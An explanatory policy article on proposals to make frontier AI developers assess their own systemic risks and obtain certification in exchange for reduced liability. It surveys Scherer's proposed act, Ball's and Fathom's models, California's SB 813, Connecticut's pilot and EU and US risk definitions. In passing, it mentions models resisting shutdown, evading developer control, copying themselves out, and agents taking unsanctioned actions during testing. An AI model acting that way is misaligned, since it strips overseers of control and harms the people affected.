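# Mandatory self-assessment of systemic risks by AI developers, with certification by a regulator

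## What the arrangement is and what problem it addresses

Mandatory self-assessment with certification is a proposed way to regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A law would require each developer to study the large-scale risks of its own models and adopt safeguards in proportion to them. A regulator, or a private body that the regulator licenses, would then certify the result. In return, the developer would face less liability if one of its models caused harm.

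The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that could arise from a model's high capabilities or wide reach. American laws usually speak of "catastrophic risk" and define it by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The examples given for the two terms overlap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions offensive hacking, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that resist correction or shutdown.

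The legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed a version of the bargain in 2016, and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed another in 2025. Most of its parts come from earlier regulation of food, chemicals and pollution.

### The sequence, step by step

No statute yet contains the whole arrangement, so this outline combines pieces of existing laws, bills and proposals.

1. A statute places a duty to assess on developers above some threshold of computing power, revenue or capability. The developer tells the regulator who it is and which of its models cross the line.
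2. The developer writes its self-assessment. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, describe what such a document would hold: the system's current uses, its goals, and a thorough account of how it could fail or do harm. The regulator receives the document, or at least a right to inspect it along with the data behind it.
3. The developer chooses its mitigations and sets them out in a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses risks and which safeguards each level of risk triggers. A mitigation is proportionate if the size of the risk justifies its burden. The regulator gets the plan and, later, records of whether the developer followed it.
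4. The developer applies for certification, either to the regulator or to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government has licensed or designated to check AI developers or systems. This is where the most sensitive material changes hands. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would give IVOs timely access to unredacted documents, staff and records, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis.
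5. The certifier grants or refuses the certificate, which is a formal finding that the developer or model meets stated requirements. If the certifier is private, the regulator learns the outcome from it. Under the federal draft, a government centre would review the IVOs' results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.
6. The certificate reduces the developer's liability. It has no effect until somebody sues, and then the developer puts it before the court. Nothing new passes to the regulator.
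7. The developer renews the certificate or loses it. To renew, it sends an updated assessment, reports of incidents and notice of any major change to the model. The first version of California's SB 813, as the law firm Pillsbury summarised it, had certifiers audit developers' risk protocols and decertify systems that fell short.

The regulator gets documents and access immediately, while the developer gets a benefit that may be worth nothing for years. The value of that benefit depends on how much the developer expects people to sue and win.

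### The information problem

The people who could write safety rules for frontier AI know less about the hazard than the developers who create it. A developer picks the training data, runs the tests and watches how customers use the model, while an agency sees what the developer publishes and what the law lets it demand.

The economist Steven Shavell treated this as a general problem of accident law. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four factors that determine whether safety rules or lawsuits are the better way to control a risk: the difference in knowledge between the authorities and private parties, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to administer. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level. Regulators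 know too little about the risk. Liability deters too little because some injurers escape suit and others are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the full damages and so have no reason to fear the unpayable part. In the model, using both is generally better. Certification in exchange for reduced liability also combines the two, but in an odd way, because it weakens liability when regulation is added.

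A firm's superior knowledge does not help the public if the firm keeps it to itself or never acquires it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that firms lack the incentive to pay for achieving public goals or to reveal what they know. A firm may not look for a hazard if it expects the search to cost more than it would gain. A legal duty to assess changes that calculation, because the firm must pay for the search anyway.

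Coglianese and Crum doubt that an agency could simply prescribe the safeguards, because it would have to know the right measures in advance for AI systems that vary widely and change fast. They give the example of a ban on racial variables, under which a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint about SB 813, which would have set up a seven-member commission on AI standards. It argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards and audit methods across every field that uses AI. The Chamber represents companies that would prefer lighter rules, but its point about expertise still stands.

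Voluntary commitments do not require an expert regulator, but a developer can usually change them at will, for instance when a competitor gets ahead. Some developers have asked for more than voluntary commitments. In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and academia to develop a testing regime by trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for "more serious and binding regulation", according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

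Developers may not know enough to assess these risks either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct, and finds little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute, a government body, recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, which suggests that an agency with skilled staff and access to the models can close part of the knowledge gap.

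### Four ways of regulating a hazard

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by whether government steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Liability after the event is a fourth approach. The table applies all four to bacteria in meat. The management-based entry describes a real American rule, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Way of regulating | What government fixes | Applied to bacteria in meat | What someone must know for it to work |
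|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive standard | The measure a firm must take | Every plant keeps carcasses below a set temperature | The regulator must know which measure works in nearly every plant |
| Performance standard | The result a firm must achieve | The finished product contains no more than a set count of bacteria | The regulator must be able to measure the result |
| Management-based regulation | The analysis and planning a firm must do | Each plant identifies its own hazards, sets its own limits and keeps records | The regulator must be able to tell good planning from bad |
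| Liability after the event | Who pays for harm | A plant compensates the customers it made ill | A court must be able to trace the illness to the plant |

Prescriptive and performance standards together make up direct standards, the safety requirements that government writes itself.

The meat rule illustrates what firms must do under management-based regulation. US inspectors had long relied on sight and smell to check carcasses, which rarely reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyze the hazards themselves. A plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing and find the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce them. For each point, it sets a limit and decides how often to check it and what to do after a breach. The plant needs no approval before it starts. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, take their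 own samples, and find the plant in violation if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated meat.

Other management-based rules require less. Massachusetts makes firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals plan how to use less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firms do not have to carry it out.

In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, performance standards suit hazards whose results government can easily measure, while prescriptive standards suit industries where firms are similar and the technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, provided that government can make firms take the public goal seriously and follow through. Frontier AI seems to fit this case. It has only a few developers, so variety among firms matters less than in food processing, but the technology changes quickly, and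 a regulator cannot measure performance by counting catastrophes. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI on similar grounds.

Steps one to three above are management-based regulation in this sense. The certificate adds an outside check, and the final element changes liability.

### Liability, and what a certificate could change

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a developer skips a biological weapons test that its competitors routinely run, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen, the victims could argue that the developer was negligent. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for the harm it causes however much care it took. For example, a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's foundations must pay for the repair even if it set the charges carefully.

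A compliance defence is a rule that meeting regulatory requirements bars or weakens a claim for damages. Under a full defence, a carmaker could end a lawsuit by proving that the car met the government's safety standard. American courts have mostly declined to treat compliance as a full defence. In a 1997 case against Volkswagen, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2017), a Georgia court called compliance "a piece of the evidentiary puzzle" rather than a complete bar to liability. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes this as the traditional view. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further against manufacturers in late 2023 and broadly excluded evidence of compliance from product liability cases. The main exception is federal pre-emption, where a federal statute overrides state-law claims. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), defendants typically raise it in cases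 about prescription drugs and motor vehicles.

In most states, a developer with a clean safety audit could already show it to a jury, so a certificate has to offer more to be of much use to the developer. One option is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court accepts that the developer used reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. This helps a developer facing a negligence claim but does little against a strict liability claim, where reasonable care is not at issue.

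### Arrangements that look similar

Under voluntary self-regulation, a developer also assesses its own risks and writes its own safeguards, but no law requires it to. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe government under management-based regulation as a "meta-regulator". Firms regulate themselves, but government keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately, a power it lacks under a voluntary scheme.

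Self-certification with no outside check goes further than a voluntary promise because the law imposes the duty, but the firm signs its own declaration that it has complied. The US rule on hazardous chemicals partly works this way. Plants certify their own operating procedures every year, though the rule also requires compliance audits every three years.

A third-party audit involves an outside reviewer but does not necessarily give the developer a legal benefit. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Assembly committee's summary of the law mentions no protection from lawsuits in return.

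Licensing is the strictest of these neighbours, because the activity may not begin without government approval. Amodei's June 2026 proposal is of this type. It takes the Federal Aviation Administration as its model and would have government block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Under certification for reduced liability, a developer without a certificate could still release its model, but it would face ordinary liability and perhaps a fine for breaching its duty. In practice the difference could shrink. If insurers or large customers refused to deal with uncertified developers, the certificate would work much like a licence. (Several bills "license" the IVOs. That controls who may check AI companies, not who may build AI.)

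Some versions of the arrangement are voluntary. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, has promoted a model in which companies can choose to be certified to a heightened standard of care and receive some protection from liability in return.

### What is law and what is still a proposal

As of December 2026, duties to manage large-scale risks are law in several places, but the exchange of certification for reduced liability remains a proposal. The EU's AI Act puts a separate tier of obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but offers them no certificate or relief from damages. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China up to 30 July 2026 and found a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models only in the EU. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers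 to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), notes that the Illinois audits begin in 2028. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, but the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) obliges no developer to hire an IVO and gives the state until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. It also makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, which is close to the ordinary American rule. Earlier drafts offered certified developers first a defence and then a rebuttable presumption, but legislators removed both. Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs, Tech Jack Solutions reported. An Ohio bill comes closer to the full exchange.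 As introduced, it provides for IVOs licensed by the Attorney General and a rebuttable presumption against liability for injury or damage from verified models, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. In Congress, none of the three major frontier AI bills had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

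## Proposals that exchange certification for reduced liability

The proposals differ most in how much legal protection a certificate gives. In the earliest, from 2016, a certificate exempts a developer from a harsh rule that the same statute would create. Under the first version of California's SB 813, it would have defeated nearly every injury claim, while under the version that became law, an audit is only a fact that a jury may weigh. Two federal bills include only part of this exchange. One imposed duties on companies without offering them legal protection in return, and the other offers immunity without any certifier.

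### Scherer's Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) outlined a statute that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban a system, so companies could still sell uncertified AI, but on much worse legal terms.

A developer seeking a certificate would start by running its own safety tests under the agency's rules. The rules would require the tests to be isolated from the outside world, perhaps by forbidding networked computers, robots or access to a 3-D printer. The developer would then submit the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment in which it had tested the system, the test results, and any other information relevant to safety. Agency staff would run further tests and compare the system with published standards, which might cover the risk of physical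 harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of human control. The agency could also limit certification to certain settings or require certain safety procedures.

This certifier repeats part of the developer's self-assessment, so it needs technical expertise that governments tend to lack. Scherer would staff it with people who have studied or worked in AI, and would choose the mix of specialists to fit current research.

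If a certified system caused harm, the injured person would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. Liability for an uncertified system would be strict. It would also be joint and several, so the injured person could collect the full damages from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. That company would then have to recover what it could from the others. If an uncertified model caused $10 million of damage and its developer had gone bankrupt, a hospital that only used the model could owe the full amount. Scherer expects this to make distributors and operators examine an uncertified system's safety features closely.

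Certified developers gain less than they appear to, because many claims against them would be negligence claims under current law too. The scheme encourages certification mostly by increasing liability for uncertified developers.

The Act would also let a plaintiff who has won in court claim any shortfall from a fund run by the agency if every company behind a certified system is insolvent. The fund would draw on fees or public money. Victims of uncertified systems would have no such fund, although the companies behind those systems may well be financially weaker. After any successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would have to publish a report like those that American investigators write after air accidents.

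AI systems change after they leave the developer, so defendants would often dispute whether the system that did the harm was still the certified one. Scherer proposes that the court settle this at a pretrial hearing. The judge would decide whether the system matched a certified version at the time of the harm and, if it did not, find the point at which it departed from one. That point would separate the defendants who face negligence claims from those who face strict liability. If a developer has a model certified, a reseller strips out a safety filter, and a clinic injures a patient using the altered model, the developer keeps its protection but the reseller loses it, and presumably the clinic does too. The agency could also withdraw protection from a developer that sells to a distributor without a licence forbidding modifications.

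These proposals suit ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. A fund large enough for the expected claims over faulty software could not pay for a pandemic, and strict liability does little to deter a company that the first judgment would bankrupt. Scherer concedes that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, it might be necessary to have a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps drugs off the market until it approves them.

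### A federal bill with duties and no reward

In November 2023 Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Its strictest duties applied to "critical-impact" systems, which the bill defined by their use, for example in running critical infrastructure or in criminal justice. The bill would have required a company deploying such a system to assess its risks, report the assessment to the Commerce Department, and self-certify that the system met the department's standards. The department could have sought civil penalties from companies that failed to comply. The bill offered no protection from private lawsuits in return. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

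This is self-certification, so a false statement stands until the department investigates. That would be a poor basis for liability relief, since a court would be limiting a victim's claim based on the defendant's own statement. Defining systems by their use also fits frontier models badly, because a general-purpose model might fall outside the strictest duties until someone used it on a power grid.

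### Ball's private governance and Fathom's model

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, moved the certifier outside government. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. Under the proposal, government authorises and oversees private bodies, and a frontier developer may opt in to oversight by one of them. The body checks that the developer meets a "heightened standard of care". In return, the developer receives protection from tort liability when customers misuse its models. (Tort is the branch of law that covers civil wrongs such as negligence.)

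Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Several private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, an idea related to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets". The regime would also compete with the status quo, because developers could choose to stay out.

The proposal lists practices that such a regime should encourage. Developers would check training data for security vulnerabilities, harden models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, monitor for illicit requests, and give the government access to models before release for national security tests. They would also publish information about their models' risks and how they manage them.

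Ball would oversee the firm as a whole, including its internal use of models, because developers now update a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) almost weekly. Such frequent updates would be a serious problem for the hearing in Scherer's Act, where a judge must match the harmful version with a certified one. Certifying the whole firm avoids this step, but if a generally careful developer releases one model recklessly, a court would need to know whether the certificate still protects the firm.

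The proposal appears to protect certified developers only from liability for customers' misuse of their models. If a fraudster uses a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims cannot recover their losses from the developer, and the fraudster may be impossible to find. If a model doing routine work breaks into a company's server without anybody asking it to, no customer has misused it, so the developer would apparently face ordinary liability. Many real cases will fall between these two. For example, if a user gives an AI agent a careless instruction and the agent does something drastic, lawyers will argue over whether the user misused it.

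Liability under civil rights and consumer protection law also stays in place. Ball would let legislators extend the scheme to algorithmic bias, but only if they extended the liability protection to cover it too.

Fathom has since promoted a version of this idea to state legislatures. In its May 2026 description, the state sets safety goals in terms of outcomes and authorises several IVOs, which develop the technical criteria and assess whether products meet the goals. Companies volunteer, and those that pass receive a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" if somebody sues them. This version offers companies much less than the one in Ball's paper, and experience in California may help explain why.

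### How California's liability shield shrank

SB 813 began in 2025 with a far broader liability shield than Ball had proposed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, describes the version of March 26. The state's Attorney General would designate one or more private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and for handling dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and models that copy themselves out of the developer's control. The plan would also require developers to disclose information including detected risks, incidents and mitigation efforts. The Attorney General could accept or reject a plan but not modify it. A designation would last three years.

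Joining was voluntary, and participants gained an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. A defendant sued for personal injury or property damage needed only to show that the AI system was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

The Senate Judiciary Committee called this near total immunity and gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The bill's only sanction would be against the certifier, which could lose its designation. Ball's proposal would not have protected the company, since its safe harbour is for developers. A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that the bill's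 defence would hold even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it. The sharpest objection came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing claims. They argued that a company could already show a court that it had met meaningful independent standards, so the new defence would matter most when the certifier's standards were inadequate, which is when an injured person most needs to sue. The argument is a good one, although the trial lawyers have an obvious interest in making it. The best reply is that juries judge with hindsight and that even a winning defendant pays for years of litigation. A firm defence would remove both problems, but for careless defendants as well as careful ones.

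The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption would protect only the developer, not the fleet operator in the example. The amendments also specified that certification applies to models and applications, not companies, the opposite of Ball's approach.

The amendment weakened the developer's protection more than it might seem. In a negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the developer was careless. Under the amended text, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption through "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary". If the presumption is that easy to overcome, the case would then proceed roughly as it would have without a certificate. The certificate would mainly help the developer against plaintiffs who have no evidence about its conduct, and they would probably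 lose anyway.

By June 2026 the bill had lost the presumption too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a quite different bill, in which a state commission would write two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether a system met existing California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded that minimum. The IVOs would specialise in the harder assessments against the advanced standard. The analysis lists no legal advantage for a developer that passed either standard.

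Amendments of August 24 removed the commission and the state's task of developing the two standards. Business Software Alliance (2026), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the amendments. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 9. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senator McNerney.

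The surviving provisions mostly set out a procedure for approving auditors. The enacted text, as reproduced on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The law does not prescribe what a developer must submit, and audits remain voluntary.

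The remaining sentence that affects liability makes an audit relevant but not conclusive. It covers any audit performed under a standard "identified under this chapter", even if an IVO did not carry out the audit or the developer did not pass it. It also does not reserve the evidence for the developer. If the ordinary rules of evidence allow the audit's contents to be admitted, a plaintiff might use them to argue that the developer was warned and did nothing.

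The Business Software Alliance complained that the bill does not specify who identifies a standard or how a court would know which standards count. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits defensively, and asked for a statement that skipping an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The enacted text does not go that far. It rules out liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but a plaintiff's lawyer can presumably still ask why a developer with billions in revenue never hired an auditor. If that question worries developers enough, the law could push them towards audits without offering them real reward.

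### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed two versions of a pilot programme in 2026. The first is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). HB 5222, which became the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), repealed and replaced that version before it could start. According to OLR (2026), an analysis of HB 5222 by the legislature's research office, the pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031.

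The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant names the risks it intends to check, proposes an acceptable level for each, and sets measurable targets with supporting data. The state therefore chooses among private definitions of acceptable risk. Developers join voluntarily and give the IVO whatever its approved process requires. Their participation must be transparent to the public. A material change to a model's training data, deployment or intended use triggers a reassessment.

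A verified developer can present its verification as evidence when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage. The evidence counts only for the specific harm or risk that the verification covers. For example, an IVO's verification of a model's safeguards against hacking does not help the developer in a suit over dangerous medical advice. A developer loses the benefit if it was reckless or worse, if it materially misled the IVO, or if it failed to make a correction the IVO required.

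When the Attorney General or a state agency brings an enforcement action, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence, which excludes evidence a developer might otherwise have used. In private suits, most courts would probably admit a safety audit anyway, so the pilot mainly makes admission more certain. The overall benefit is therefore hard to see. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, a commentary by a Connecticut business association, objects that the programme provides no "true legal safe harbor". Fathom calls the evidence rule a "meaningful market incentive". The business association's view of the legal benefit is more convincing.

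The replacement also fixed a drafting problem in the first version, which put the permission to use verification in private suits and the ban on using it in state enforcement in a single subdivision, and said that the subdivision "shall not apply" to a developer that had acted recklessly. Read literally, this removed the ban for reckless developers as well as the permission. Under the new rule, as OLR describes it, the evidence is inadmissible if the developer behaved in one of the listed ways.

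The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. By then it should know how many developers have joined, but it is unlikely to know how much verification helps developers in court, because a serious injury case can easily take longer than that to reach a verdict.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It relies on publication instead of certification. A developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training, evaluation and limitations, and the model's specification, which sets out how the developer intends it to behave. The developer would also have to document known failures and keep the documents up to date. In return, it would be immune from civil suits over the model's errors when a "learned professional", such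 as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. The professional would remain responsible for using it with care. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud by the developer.

Disclosure is voluntary under this bill, but a developer that does not disclose will face ordinary liability. No one checks whether the model is safe enough, so a developer could publish an honest but alarming list of failures and still qualify for immunity. That may be tolerable where a trained professional reads the list and decides whether to rely on the model. The bill has little to do with large-scale risks, because the immunity applies only when a professional uses the model to serve a client, and would not apply if someone used it to build a biological weapon.

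### The benefits in order of strength

The table runs from the weakest legal benefit to the strongest.

| Benefit | Effect on the injured person's case | Where it appears | Must developers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury may hear about the audit or verification and decides what it is worth | SB 813 as signed; Connecticut's pilot | No |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the injured person shows otherwise | SB 813 after the April 2025 amendments; the Ohio bill | Not in California |
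| Negligence in place of strict liability | The injured person must prove carelessness, which victims of uncertified systems need not do | Scherer's Act | No |
| Cap on damages | The injured person can win but collects only up to a limit | None of these AI schemes; the Price-Anderson Act does this for American nuclear plants | Not applicable |
| Immunity | The claim fails even if the developer was careless | SB 813 in March 2025; Ball, for misuse by customers; the RISE Act, for use by professionals | No |

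The Thune-Klobuchar bill has no row because it offered no benefit.

The order is rough. A $1 billion cap does nothing for a developer that owes $10 million, but it removes 98 percent of a $50 billion claim, so for catastrophic harm a cap comes close to immunity. The first two rows can also be nearly identical. A presumption helps a developer little more than the right to show the jury an audit if any contrary evidence can defeat it, whereas one that only overwhelming proof could defeat would approach a full defence. Replacing strict liability with negligence helps a developer only if it would otherwise face strict liability, so Scherer's Act has to impose strict liability first.

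The breadth of a liability protection matters as much as its strength. The protection in the first version of SB 813 applied to almost any physical injury or property damage from a certified system, and to every defendant. Ball's immunity is just as complete where it applies, but it excludes harm that a model causes without misuse, so it would offer little to a developer that mostly fears losing control of its own models.

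### What changes when assessment is compulsory

Developers deciding whether to join an opt-in scheme compare the legal benefit with the cost of the audit and the risk that the auditor finds something embarrassing that later comes up in court. If the benefit is small, few will join, and those that do may already have been careful. Designers therefore have a reason to offer a large benefit, but a large benefit takes rights away from injured people, and the one proposed in California was changed in less than two months.

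If certification is mandatory, the law doesn't need to offer reduced liability to attract developers. The coalition that opposed the first SB 813 told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the best option was to require regulation, as the law does for other products that can do substantial harm. The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to verify compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate. The summary of the draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no protection from lawsuits in exchange. A framework that Anthropic published the same month would require developers to engage independent evaluators and leave those evaluators largely free to publish their criticisms. The committee's summary of that framework doesn't mention protection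 from lawsuits either.

Compulsory certification also makes an injured person's case against an uncertified developer easier, without any change to the law of damages. Unlike a developer that stays out of a voluntary programme, one that lacks a legally required certificate has violated a safety statute, and American courts commonly treat such a violation as evidence of negligence or even as negligence in itself.

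Liability relief could still be useful if the law required the assessment but left certification optional. Developers would already have done most of the work, so a modest benefit might be enough to persuade them to seek certification. If the law required both, the relief would not lead any more developers to seek certification. Its supporters would have to defend it on other grounds, such as making developers' legal costs more predictable or winning enough votes to pass the bill.

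## Which developers and which risks are covered

A developer has to assess its models only if it meets the law's thresholds, and only for the harms the law defines. The EU defines those harms broadly and rather vaguely. California, New York and Illinois list a few kinds of disaster and set a computing threshold ten times the EU's.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) breaks the Act's definition of systemic risk into its parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from a model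 into the products other companies build on it.

The word "specific" greatly narrows the definition. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a harm that older models cause just as readily seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it affects. Hacker and colleagues call this a conceptual error. They accept that a law might cover only some developers in order to spare small firms or draw a clear line, but the Act implies that less advanced models cannot create systemic risk, even though companies have built older models such as GPT-3 into a vast number of applications.

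Which models count as "most advanced" can also change over time. If the term means the current leaders, a model could leave the category when a competitor releases something better, even if just as many people still use it. Hacker and colleagues prefer a fairly stable level of capability. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, rejects a fixed level in its guidelines.

The market condition probably excludes fewer risks than it appears to. Hacker and colleagues object to the condition, but they also argue that biased hiring meets it by keeping qualified people out of jobs and so lowering productivity. Lawyers could make a similar argument about almost any widespread harm.

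Unreleased models are a more serious omission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that the duties arise when a provider places the model on the EU market, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research might have no duty to assess it.

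### Catastrophic risk in the three state laws

The three American laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

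- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Because the definition includes development, storage and use, it covers models that never leave the company.

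Before its amendment in 2026, New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test is much harder to meet, because a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic is foreseeable and surely material, but not probable.

Even the current wording misses some disasters. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a power grid, the attack seems to fit none of the three descriptions, because humans are overseeing it. If a model that controls trains malfunctions and 200 people die, a court would be unlikely to treat the deaths as murder or assault, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

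| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's annual revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million, including affiliates, for the duty to assess |
| Deaths or serious injuries | No number | More than 50 people in one incident |
| Property damage | No number | More than $1 billion in one incident |
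| Can a regulator add a model below the computing threshold? | Yes | No |

(An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.)

### How a developer comes under the duty

In the EU, a model that crosses the computing threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will be crossed. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. Under the AI Office's guidelines, benchmark results could support that argument. Hacker and colleagues think good safeguards should not count as support, because the Act requires safeguards precisely where the underlying risk exists. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

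The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach once 10,000 businesses registered in the EU have access to it. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

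The state laws cover developers automatically. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework requirement does not begin in Illinois until January 2028. The law firm still regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers deploy their models nationwide.

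No state agency designates developers as covered, so a developer has no designation to contest. If it believes the law doesn't cover it, it can decline to comply and defend itself if the Attorney General sues. New York and Illinois do require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. In New York, a developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

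The three laws differ slightly on companies that adapt other developers' models. California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power itself, so a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model does not qualify. Illinois omits those words, which leaves more room to argue that the start-up has trained a frontier model. The revenue threshold would still exempt it from writing a framework.

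### The wider meaning in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, also requires companies to assess systemic risks, but it selects them by audience. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law lists categories of risk instead of defining the term:

- illegal content
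- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or physical and mental well-being

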